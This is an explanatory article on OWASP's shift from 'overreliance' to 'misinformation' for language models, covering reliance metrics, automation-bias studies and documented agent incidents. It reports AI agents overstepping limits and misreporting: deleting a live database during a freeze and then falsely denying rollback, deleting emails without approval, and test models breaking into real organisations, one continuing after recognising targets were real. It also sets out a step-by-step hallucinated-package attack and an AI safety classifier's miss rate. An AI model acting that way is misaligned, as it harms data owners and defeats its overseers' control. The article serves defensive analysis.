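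OWASP rewrote the definition of overreliance for version 1.1 to start with the model's errors and only then mention the people or systems that trust them. In OWASP's *LLM09*, overreliance can occur when a model produces erroneous information in an authoritative manner. The change was incomplete, because OWASP kept a one-line summary at the front of version 1.1 that still began with systems or people "overly depending" on LLMs.

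OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* defines the renamed entry as false or misleading information that appears credible. Overreliance became "a related issue" that makes the effects worse. The passage describes it as something users do and no longer mentions systems that trust the output. OWASP is more explicit than before, though, that harm doesn't require an active attacker, and makes this point in a scenario where a company's inaccurate chatbot for medical diagnosis leads to patients being harmed.

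The 2026 edition again covers programs that rely on a model's output, as well as people. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), misinformation now means incorrect, incomplete, unsupported or misleading output that looks credible enough to influence a human decision, an automated workflow or an agent's action.

| Version | Where the definition begins | Who or what trusts the output |
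|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (August 2023) | Dependence without oversight | People and systems |
| 1.1 (October 2023) | Erroneous output in an authoritative tone | People and systems |
| 2025 edition | False or misleading output that appears credible | Users |
| 2026 edition | Wrong or unsupported output that appears credible | People, automated workflows and agents |

### Did OWASP explain the new name?

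When OWASP (2024) announced the 2025 edition, it described four changes: a broader entry on unbounded consumption, new entries on embeddings and leaked system prompts, and an expanded entry on excessive agency. It did not mention that overreliance had been renamed misinformation, and the entry itself gives no reason for the change.

The closest thing to an explanation comes from Rock Lambros, a security consultant who joined work on the 2025 edition near its end. In ITSPmagazine's *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, an interview with a machine-generated transcript, he said the original list was mostly about technical risks to models. He thought the misinformation entry reflected how much people had come to depend on LLMs for communication and decisions. But OWASP had included overreliance since the first draft, and growing dependence would have been an equally good reason to keep the old name.

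The change confused at least one outside reader. The security company Tripwire described the 2025 entry as "expanded to address overreliance", although the previous version was already entirely about overreliance.

### What did the change gain and lose?

The new emphasis suits the developers who use the list, because they can improve a model's output but have little control over how carefully users read it. The first two measures in the 2025 entry both address output: retrieval-augmented generation, which gives the model relevant documents from a trusted source before it answers, and fine-tuning, which trains it further on selected examples. Testers can also count false answers without recruiting users.

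"Overreliance" is also an awkward word for errors inside an automated system, where nobody may read the output. SecureFlag's *Misinformation Vulnerability in LLM*, a training company's page that closely follows the 2026 definition, explains that an agent's error is often an incorrect belief about the current state of a resource. A refund agent might state that a customer has returned a pair of shoes when the warehouse has no record of them, and the next step in the workflow pays the refund. Invicti describes a similar case, in which a coding assistant reports a critical vulnerability that does not exist and an engineer spends three hours looking for it.

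The main loss in the renaming is the emphasis on reliance, since a false answer does no harm if nobody acts on it. Sandy Dunn, a security chief who contributed to the OWASP project, gave an example in the ITSPmagazine interview. She had asked a model to remove duplicates from a list of about 70 terms for an OWASP glossary. She meant exact duplicates, but the model also removed similar terms and returned only ten. She noticed, so the error did little harm. A developer counting wrong outputs would include this case, even though it involved no overreliance.

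SecureFlag retains the older concern when it says the core risk is that wrong output "is trusted and acted upon". OWASP's reported wording for 2026 partly reflects this by requiring output to be credible enough to influence a decision or action. However, that criterion describes the output and leaves out whether the person who received it had the time, the knowledge or any reason to check.

The new name also fits some cases badly. OWASP's 2023 scenario involves accidental plagiarism, but a plagiarised paragraph may be accurate. The 2025 entry still includes insecure code. Code that does what the developer asked but has a security hole is not false in the usual sense, though the developer can still rely on it too much.

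Some public guidance still uses the old name. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre describes overreliance as a vulnerability that arises when people or systems treat a model's output as correct without appropriate checks. It advises organisations to have a person review high-impact output and to avoid letting a model's answer automatically trigger a payment, an email or a configuration change. These measures would help even if the model's error rate never improved.

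### A false answer and an unsafe one

Misinformation is easy to confuse with improper output handling, which also concerns a model's output. In version 1.1, OWASP explained that insecure output handling, as that entry was then called, was about validating output before it passes to other components, while overreliance was about depending on the output's accuracy and appropriateness.

One of OWASP's scenarios for insecure output handling involves no false information. A user of a chat interface to a database asks for a query that deletes every table, and the model writes a correct one. If the application runs the query without checking it, the tables are deleted. The application should refuse a destructive command even when the model has written it correctly.

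The opposite happens when a model calculates a refund of £480 and the correct amount is £48. The payment software handles the output properly, but it has no technical reason to reject the wrong amount, because £480 is a valid number in the right format.

Limits on agency may not stop the wrong refund either, because £480 may be below the limit for a single payment. SecureFlag recommends checking a consequential action against the state of the resource, using an authoritative source rather than earlier model output. For the refund, this means looking up the order and comparing the amounts. The check works whether the wrong amount came from the model's arithmetic error or a customer's deception.

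### How can overreliance be measured?

A simple measure is the share of wrong outputs that people accept. It needs a companion, because someone could avoid every error by rejecting everything. The companion is the share of right outputs that people reject, often called underreliance:

- Overreliance rate = wrong outputs accepted ÷ all wrong outputs
- Underreliance rate = right outputs rejected ÷ all right outputs

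Suppose three reviewers each check the same 200 answers from a model, of which 180 are right and 20 are wrong.

| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Answers accepted in total | Overreliance rate | Underreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 12 | 9 | 183 | 60% | 5% |
| Reviewer B | 3 | 0 | 183 | 15% | 0% |
| Reviewer C | 2 | 72 | 110 | 10% | 40% |

Reviewers A and B both accept 183 answers, or 91.5%, yet A lets through four times as many errors. The total acceptance rate therefore can't show whether a reviewer relies on the model too much. Reviewer C catches one more error than B but rejects 72 good answers. That might be worthwhile when checking drug doses but not restaurant suggestions.

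The number of errors that get past users equals the number of outputs, multiplied by the model's error rate, multiplied by the overreliance rate, which is the share of errors that users accept. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and users accept 40% of its errors, 40 errors get through in every 1,000 outputs. If a better model is wrong only 5% of the time, but users trust it more and accept 90% of its errors, 45 get through. A team that tracked only false output would record a large improvement even though the harm had slightly increased.

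These rates are only a proxy for overreliance. A missed error counts against a reviewer even if they checked the answer carefully and the error was subtle. Someone who approves everything unread looks perfect as long as the model is right. Measuring the overreliance rate also requires knowing which outputs were wrong, which is easy in an experiment but often difficult at work.

### Automation bias

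Overreliance is a much older problem than language models. Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, reviewed how people work with automated systems such as autopilots and alarms. They used "misuse" for overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. They used "disuse" for neglecting automation that would have helped, such as when an operator ignores an alarm after too many false alerts. Misuse and disuse correspond closely to the overreliance and underreliance rates.

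Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own search for information. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experimental research and describes two kinds of error. People make errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission when they miss a problem because the aid did not point it out.

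The mail assistant could cause either kind of error. The user makes an error of commission if the summary gives the wrong date for a meeting and they turn up on the wrong day. An error of omission occurs if the summary leaves out a message about an overdue bill and the user never opens the inbox. A warning to check the output is less likely to prevent the omission, because the summary contains nothing about the bill to check.

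Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners, and that training or instructions do not prevent it. They also linked complacency, or poor monitoring of an automated system, to situations where several tasks compete for people's attention. OWASP's 2025 measures include user training and clear communication about the model's limits. These may still be worth having, but the older research gives little reason to depend on them alone.

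### What have experiments with language models found?

An early study, *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023), gave 47 people security-related programming tasks; 33 had access to an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 did not. The people with the assistant wrote significantly less secure code overall, and they were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Among them, those who trusted the assistant less and put more work into their prompts produced fewer vulnerabilities.

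The study is now mainly of historical interest. Codex is several generations old, the sample was small, and a current model might write safer code than most of the participants. The result about confidence depends less on the model. If people make more mistakes but feel more confident in their work, they have less reason to check it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) was a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received the ordinary recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

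The doctors given ordinary recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The doctors could choose whether to use the recommendations, and they had other sources available. The trial was small and used written cases rather than patients, but it supports the earlier conclusion that expertise and training do not remove the problem. Because every participant had received training, the trial can't show whether training helped.

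Shaw and Nave (2026) ran larger experiments, with a total of 1,372 participants, for *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. People answered reasoning problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could consult a chatbot secretly set up to be right on some problems and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people with no chatbot when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong.

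In a later experiment, Shaw and Nave paid participants for correct answers and told them after each problem whether they had been right. Participants did better, but wrong answers from the chatbot still reduced their accuracy, so carelessness from a lack of incentive cannot fully explain the effect. However, the problems were chosen to be misleading, and people may be more alert in work they know well.

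### Which changes make people check?

Having a model explain its answers, so that users can judge the reasoning, can increase overreliance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan, Liao and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 participants. Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers when they were right, which reduced underreliance, but also when they were wrong, which increased overreliance. Participants seem mostly to have taken a fluent explanation of a false answer as a reason to believe it.

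Sources worked better, as participants relied less on wrong answers that came with them. They also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies, probably because these suggested a mistake. The finding on sources supports the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's advice to link to original documents and encourage people to open them. It also fits a measure in OWASP's 2026 edition that, according to Infosecurity Magazine, requires outputs to rest on authoritative and current sources. A link helps less if the model misstates the source and nobody opens it.

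Another approach is to make people think before they see the answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several designs on 199 participants, using a simulated AI adviser rather than a language model. Some designs required people to make their own decision first, or to wait for the recommendation. These designs reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants liked them less. If a company adds such a step to every decision, its staff may look for ways around it.

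### How does an invented package name become an attack?

In software development, an otherwise harmless wrong answer can give an attacker an opening. Programmers usually install packages of ready-made code from public registries, where almost anyone can publish. A model that writes code sometimes includes the name of a package that does not exist.

Spracklen and colleagues (2025) measured how often models refer to nonexistent packages in *We Have a Package for You!*. They had 16 models generate 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, which referred to packages 2.23 million times. Of those references, 19.7% were to packages that did not exist. The average was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models, and together the models invented 205,474 different names. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates do not describe current products.

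Repetition matters more to an attacker than the overall rate, because if a model invents a name only once, no other developer will receive it. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced invented names and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. An attacker could therefore find the names that recur by asking a model ordinary programming questions.

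OWASP uses this method as a scenario in the 2025 entry. Step by step, it works like this:

1. A developer asks a coding assistant for help, and the model's code includes an invented package name.
2. The developer tries to install the package. The registry has nothing under that name, so the installation fails and the developer looks for an alternative.
3. An attacker puts similar questions to the same assistant and notes the names that keep recurring.
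4. The attacker publishes a malicious package under one of those names.
5. Another developer receives the same suggestion. This time the installation succeeds, and the attacker's code runs on the developer's machine.

The model makes the same error in the first step and the last. At first, the failed installation exposes it. Once the attacker has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the developer loses the most obvious warning. Checking that the package exists then offers no protection. The developer has to check who published it, how long it has been available and whether other projects use it, or install only from the company's approved list.

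In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, published for the company Lasso Security, the security researcher Lanyado (2024) showed that people will install such a package. He registered an empty one under huggingface-cli, a name that models had repeatedly invented, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. He also found the name in the installation instructions of a project from the Chinese company Alibaba. A download does not prove that a developer trusted a chatbot, because the name had by then spread to places where people could copy it from each other. This spread is itself dangerous, because someone who never used the model can install the package.

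The case also shows why a trigger can be hard to classify, since the final damage requires an attacker but the first error does not. OWASP could reasonably file the incident under misinformation or supply chain. A developer who checked the package would have prevented it either way.

### Does human approval work?

Human approval, OWASP's remedy for excessive autonomy, fails if the approver relies on the model too much. After approving 30 harmless messages in a morning, the mail assistant's user may only glance at the thirty-first.

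By default, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests, according to *Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic was concerned about approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The figure is consistent with fatigue but doesn't prove it. Suppose users approve 9,300 of 10,000 requests and refuse 700. If 100 of the requests were harmful, the 700 refusals could include all of them or none of them, so the overreliance rate could be anything from 0% to 100%. Careful users would also approve most requests from an agent that usually asks for sensible things. To measure overreliance, Anthropic would need to know which requests users should have refused.

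Anthropic responded by letting a second model make many of the decisions. In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. There is no figure for how many of the same actions users would have approved, so nobody can say whether the classifier is better or worse than the people it replaces. Fatigue doesn't make it less accurate, but it is also a model and can be wrong.

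In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, Anthropic (2026) found that new users let Claude Code approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

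This may be a sensible use of attention, because a person who reads one important step properly can do more good than one who clicks through fifty. But Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency among people watching mostly reliable systems. The extra interruptions show that users were still paying some attention, but not how many harmful actions went through. An interruption may also come too late for an action that cannot be undone.

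An approval request can also mislead the user. In version 1.1, OWASP warned that a compromised model may hide or manipulate information before the user sees it. If the mail assistant's model writes the summary above the "approve" button, the user might read "Reply to builder about invoice" and never see the promise to pay. A model that hasn't been compromised could write the same summary if it misinterpreted the request. The application should therefore show the recipient and full text taken directly from the call it is about to carry out.

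A company can also test its approvers. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into luggage scans to see whether screeners notice them. An employer could similarly add a few simulated harmful requests to an agent's approval queue. Because the employer would know which requests were wrong, it could calculate the overreliance rate instead of guessing it from the number of approvals. If staff accepted half of the planted requests, the approval step would be a weak defence.

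Removing an agent's unnecessary functions also helps, because it leaves people with fewer requests to judge. OWASP's 2025 entry on misinformation recommends training human reviewers to avoid overreliance, but a reviewer has a better chance of checking three requests a day than three hundred.

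## Which real failures happened without an attacker?

An approval step protects a user only if the software stops and waits for approval. In two well-known agent failures, the user had told the agent not to act without permission, but nothing outside the model enforced the instruction. Nobody has reported an attacker in either case. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the data security company Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The cases below are among the best documented, although several rest largely on the account of one person or one company.

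### Replit and the code freeze

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing Replit, a platform whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language instructions. Lemkin had been working with the agent for nine days and had built his whole app on Replit, including its database, according to an interview with Replit's chief executive excerpted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent needed to create and change data to do this work, and it could also run commands on the live database.

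Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted that database during a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any change to the live system. The database held information on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The model's own output triggered the deletion, and nobody has established why it produced those commands. Tom's Hardware quotes a statement from the agent that it had "panicked" and acted without permission. The model generated that statement afterwards, when Lemkin pressed it for an explanation, so it is poor evidence of the cause.

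The freeze did not remove the agent's access to the data. Sergei Zhitinsky, the founder of Git in Sky, says in RIAMO's *ИИ-агенты навредили компаниям в 188 случаях без взлома* that a ban that exists only in a conversation with a model has no technical effect. The database would have rejected the command if the agent's account had lacked the right to delete.

The freeze also shows that a system's intended operation can change while its permissions stay the same. The agent needed some ability to change data while it was building the app but none during the freeze, so permissions that had been reasonable the day before became excessive.

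The model then wrongly told Lemkin that he could not undo the deletion. The Stack noted that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback feature, which returns an app and its database to an earlier saved version. The Stack thought Lemkin had believed the model, but according to the software blogger Vanlightly, he tried a rollback anyway and got his data back. If he had accepted the model's answer, he might have given up data that a standard feature could restore. The deletion was a case of excessive agency, but the false statement about rollback belongs under misinformation. So do the fabricated test results described on the *SaaStr* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

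Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit acknowledged the deletion. The newsletter Leo's Lightbulbs reports that the chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, refunded Lemkin and said that the deletion "should never be possible". He promised to separate the agent from live systems, while a company spokesperson blamed hallucination. Reducing hallucination would lead to fewer wrong commands, but separation would keep the remaining ones away from live data.

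### OpenClaw and the missing instruction

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected it to her main email inbox after the same setup had worked on a test inbox for weeks. She told it to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages without asking. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* quotes her account of failing to stop it from her phone and running to the computer "like I was defusing a bomb".

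Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives Yue's likely explanation, which involves a process called context compaction. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, known as its context window. When a long session fills the window, the agent's software compresses the earlier text to make room. If Yue is right, the failure probably unfolded like this:

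1. Yue tells the agent to confirm before acting, and her instruction becomes part of the text that the model receives at each step.
2. The agent works through her main inbox, and the messages fill the context window.
3. The software compresses the earlier text, and the shorter version leaves out her instruction.
4. The model, which no longer receives the instruction, outputs calls to delete messages.
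5. The extension carries out the calls, because it has no approval step of its own.

This would also explain why the weeks of testing were misleading. If the test inbox was too small to fill the context window, the agent never had to work without the instruction. The testing gave Yue good reason to trust the agent with a small inbox, but it was weak evidence of how the agent would handle a large one.

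All the accounts of the damage trace back to Yue's posts, but they differ on its size. Çıtak (2026), in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent*, reports more than 200 lost emails. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, refers to hundreds. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page records only that the agent attempted to delete emails.

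People also disagreed about the cause. The OECD monitor blamed a malfunctioning agent that ignored a safety rule. Fortune (2026) treated the incident as an embarrassment for Yue, whose job is AI safety. A user on X suspected she had left in instructions telling the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find, though she might have missed something.

OWASP's category applies however this is settled. Claw Times, a news site about agents, reports that OWASP included the deletion in its round-up of eight incidents from the first quarter of 2026 and related it to excessive autonomy. That fits, because deleting hundreds of messages is a high-impact action and nothing independent checked it. If the extension had asked Yue to confirm each batch of deletions, losing her instruction would not have mattered. A stop command should also work regardless of what the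 model does, for example by cutting off the extension's access to the mailbox.

Claw Times introduces the eight incidents as "attack patterns", although nobody attacked Yue's inbox. SC Media also summarises the round-up as being about attackers shifting to new weaknesses, but adds that many of the risks come from misconfiguration, excessive permissions and design flaws. Only the second point applies to the OpenClaw case.

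A less famous case from late 2026 shows all three root causes more clearly. William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Anthropic's Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. According to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, he returned from lunch to find a message that Claude had accidentally deleted his current syllabus and a year of notes. He recovered the files through Dropbox.

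Changing page numbers does not require permission to delete documents or any access to the current syllabus. An agent that could edit only a copy of the old notes could have gotten page numbers wrong, but it could not have caused this loss. The account is Baude's, but it includes the agent's messages and a clearly defined task, so it is easier to tell which access was excessive.

### Was the AWS outage user error?

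In December 2025, a service run by Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud division, went down for 13 hours. The Standard's *Amazons cloud unit hit was hit by least two outages* summarises the Financial Times report that revealed the outage in early 2026. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make certain changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee quoted in The Stack said that engineers had let the agent resolve a problem without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

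Amazon published a reply attributing the event to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", rather than AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, and only in one of Amazon's 39 regions. It also said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. The Decoder adds that the region was in mainland China. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage, but Amazon called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false.

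In its reply, Amazon did not say how long the December event lasted or address the claim that Kiro had chosen to delete the environment, so that claim rests on the accounts of anonymous employees. The explanation about access controls comes from Amazon, which sells Kiro and has an interest in defending it.

The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, which is a set of permissions that a person or program can use. In *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the company says the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". OWASP calls this excessive permissions, so Amazon's explanation supports classifying the incident as excessive agency. That classification would be wrong only if the engineer had clearly asked Kiro to delete the environment, because the output would then have been what the user wanted.

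Amazon's best argument was that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. A conventional script or a tired engineer could have used the same role to delete the same environment, and correcting the role protects against both. A company that blamed only the model might wait for a better one and leave the permissions unchanged.

Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same mistake, but in this case a person didn't. The distinction matters because access that is acceptable for an experienced engineer can be excessive for an agent. An engineer might have permission for years to delete a live environment and never consider using it to fix a small fault, whereas an agent with the same permission might delete the environment as an ordinary repair. However, The Decoder reports that Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.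 If that is right, the difference between the engineer and the agent may be smaller than Gizmodo suggests.

The incident also shows that OWASP's advice to run extensions under the individual user's identity does not help when the user's own account has too much access.

Amazon said that by default Kiro asks for authorisation before taking any action, so broad permissions do not fully explain the event either. Amazon has not said whether the engineer had turned off that step, the step failed, or the engineer approved the deletion. The employee's remark about letting the agent work without intervention suggests that the step was off, which would be excessive autonomy. If the engineer approved the deletion without understanding it, that would be overreliance.

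After the event, Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Before that, one person's mistake with one role could take down a service. The person who set the role may have made a user error, but Amazon had chosen to operate without a second check, so "design fault" also describes the event. Because the user and the designers both worked for Amazon, the label makes little difference to who should fix the problem, but it matters more to a customer deciding whether to buy Kiro.

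A similar argument followed the loss of a Swedish television season in October 2026. Sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent with access to a production server had deleted the finished edit of *The Challenge Sverige*. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, the broadcaster, TV4, investigated and blamed "the human factor". Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* reports that the backup system had also failed, and that TV4 postponed the programme from November 22 to 2027 so the producers could re-edit the surviving footage. "The human factor" could mean that a person deleted the files or gave an agent the power to delete them, so nobody can assign a root cause without more detail.

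### Who was responsible for Air Canada's chatbot?

A system with no ability to act can still cause a loss if someone trusts its answer. OWASP's first example of misinformation in the 2025 edition is Air Canada's chatbot. On November 11, 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It answered that passengers could apply after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow this. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and later applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused it.

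Moffatt took the airline to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal treated the complaint as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result.

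Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the website, that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, and that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

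Air Canada also pointed out that the correct policy was on another page. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

This reasoning makes it hard to accuse Moffatt of overreliance. The overreliance rate would count this as a wrong answer accepted, but a passenger can't know a chatbot's error rate. Air Canada could have tested the chatbot, and was arguably the one that relied on it too much, by giving customers its answers without adequate checks. OWASP's 2023 wording fits this reading better than the 2025 text, which limits overreliance to users.

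The tribunal calculated that Moffatt had paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for flights that should have cost 979.48. It awarded the difference of 650.88 dollars, or 812.02 dollars with interest and fees. OWASP describes misinformation to "travelers" that led to operational disruptions, but the case involved one passenger and the tribunal mentioned no disruption.

The case has two other limits as an example. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since the conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The airline also tried to rely on its contract terms but never supplied them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer could have shifted responsibility to the passenger.

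### False citations in court

Courts have reached the opposite conclusion about lawyers who trust a chatbot. The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the supposed decisions, which ChatGPT had also generated.

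In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, both for failing to check their sources and for standing by the false cases after others challenged them. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify citations and can look them up in court records, so trusting the model without checking was unreasonable. Moffatt had no such duty and no obvious reason to doubt the airline's website.

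A more recent case shows how the loss can fall on someone who never used the model. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which the defendant's lawyer filed a brief citing 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. After the court warned him, he submitted more false citations. He said he had put the brief through three rounds of AI review, but he had never checked the citations himself. AI review can repeat the error it is meant to catch, but a search of court records would have shown that the cases were missing.

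In February 2026, Judge Katherine Failla entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case without a trial. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs. She objected to his repeated refusal to verify the results of his AI legal research, not to the use of AI itself.

*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Damien Charlotin's database of these filings had reached 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026. The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on fabricated AI material, along with a few in which the use of AI was only alleged. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed, so it cannot show how often the failure happens. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes that most of the cases involve people representing themselves,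 who may not know that a convincing citation can be fake.

The numbers may have begun to fall. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in roughly the first half of the fourth, though the latest figures may rise as he finds more decisions. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, and he does not regard the total as large. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* described the problem as accelerating, because the database listed 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. The two descriptions can both be correct, since 2026 was much worse than 2025 but its later quarters were better than its first.

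If models make fewer errors, lawyers who check nothing will get into trouble less often, so a fall in invented cases would not mean that lawyers had started checking. Legal Reader cites an analysis by the company LawDistrict of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were invented citations and 26% were misdescriptions of real cases. Misdescriptions are harder to spot because somebody has to read the case to discover that it does not support the argument, whereas a search will show that an invented case is missing.

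### When the system itself is the intruder

On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed a failure that is much harder to classify. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models reached real systems and, at least at first, treated them as part of the exercise.

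In the most serious incident, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, harmful software from the test ran on 15 real systems. The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after OpenAI reported a similar event. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

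No outsider directed the models, and nobody at Anthropic or Irregular intended to enter those systems, so there was no attacker in the everyday sense. For the three organisations, though, it was an intrusion like any other, and an investigator examining one of them would find an attack. MITRE's broader definition of an attacker could cover the models themselves.

Excessive agency describes Anthropic's side of the incidents well. The tests measured hacking ability, so the models needed hacking tools but not access to the public internet. The main root cause was therefore excessive permissions. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every connection beforehand and monitoring the tests in real time would have helped. It also thought a clearer prompt about which systems were off limits would probably have prevented the incidents. Such a prompt is worth having, but the Replit case shows why a written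 limit should not be the only safeguard.

The trigger is less clear. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools. The models had been given a false statement about their environment, and most of their behaviour followed from it. But in all four runs of one test, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the target as real in its written reasoning and continued. The newest of the three models stopped when it reached the same conclusion. The operational mistake explains how the models reached real systems, but not why one of them continued after identifying a target as real. Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from the three incidents, which were not a controlled comparison.

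Anthropic did not blame its partner, and said that many factors had contributed but that it was approaching the fixes as though the responsibility were its own. Nearly all the detail comes from Anthropic, which said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. In *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026), Kok Tin Gan of the security company NyxLab said that developers who give an AI a goal and let it choose the method should expect actions outside the intended scope. He wanted more attention to what authority the systems have and which actions require approval.

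OpenAI's incident fits excessive agency less easily. According to Anthropic, OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave an isolated environment, whereas the Claude models used a connection that was already open. Removing unnecessary permissions helps less when a system gains access that nobody granted.

Whether a later incident counts as a failure without an attacker depends on one person's intentions. In October 2026, an AI security tool took customer names, contact details and business messages from the American software company WorkOS. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) reports that a researcher came forward and said the tool had left his test environment by accident. WorkOS and an independent investigator checked his technical evidence and confirmed that his tool was responsible, but they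 had not made public how it got out. The researcher himself is the source for the claims that the intrusion was accidental and that he deleted the data. If he had meant to break in, the incident would be an attack, even though the technical record at WorkOS could look exactly the same.

### The incidents by root cause

OWASP cites the Air Canada case and false legal citations as examples of misinformation. The other classifications in the table come from applying OWASP's definitions to the reported facts, so the AWS classification in particular could change if Amazon released more detail.

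| Incident | Excessive functionality | Excessive permissions | Excessive autonomy | Misinformation or overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, 2025 | Not clear: building the app required database commands | Yes: the agent could delete live data during a freeze | Yes: no independent check before the deletion | Yes: the model falsely stated that rollback was impossible |
| OpenClaw, 2026 | Not clear: managing an inbox may require deletion | Not clear, for the same reason | Yes: the approval rule existed only in the model's instructions | Partly: success on a test inbox encouraged trust |
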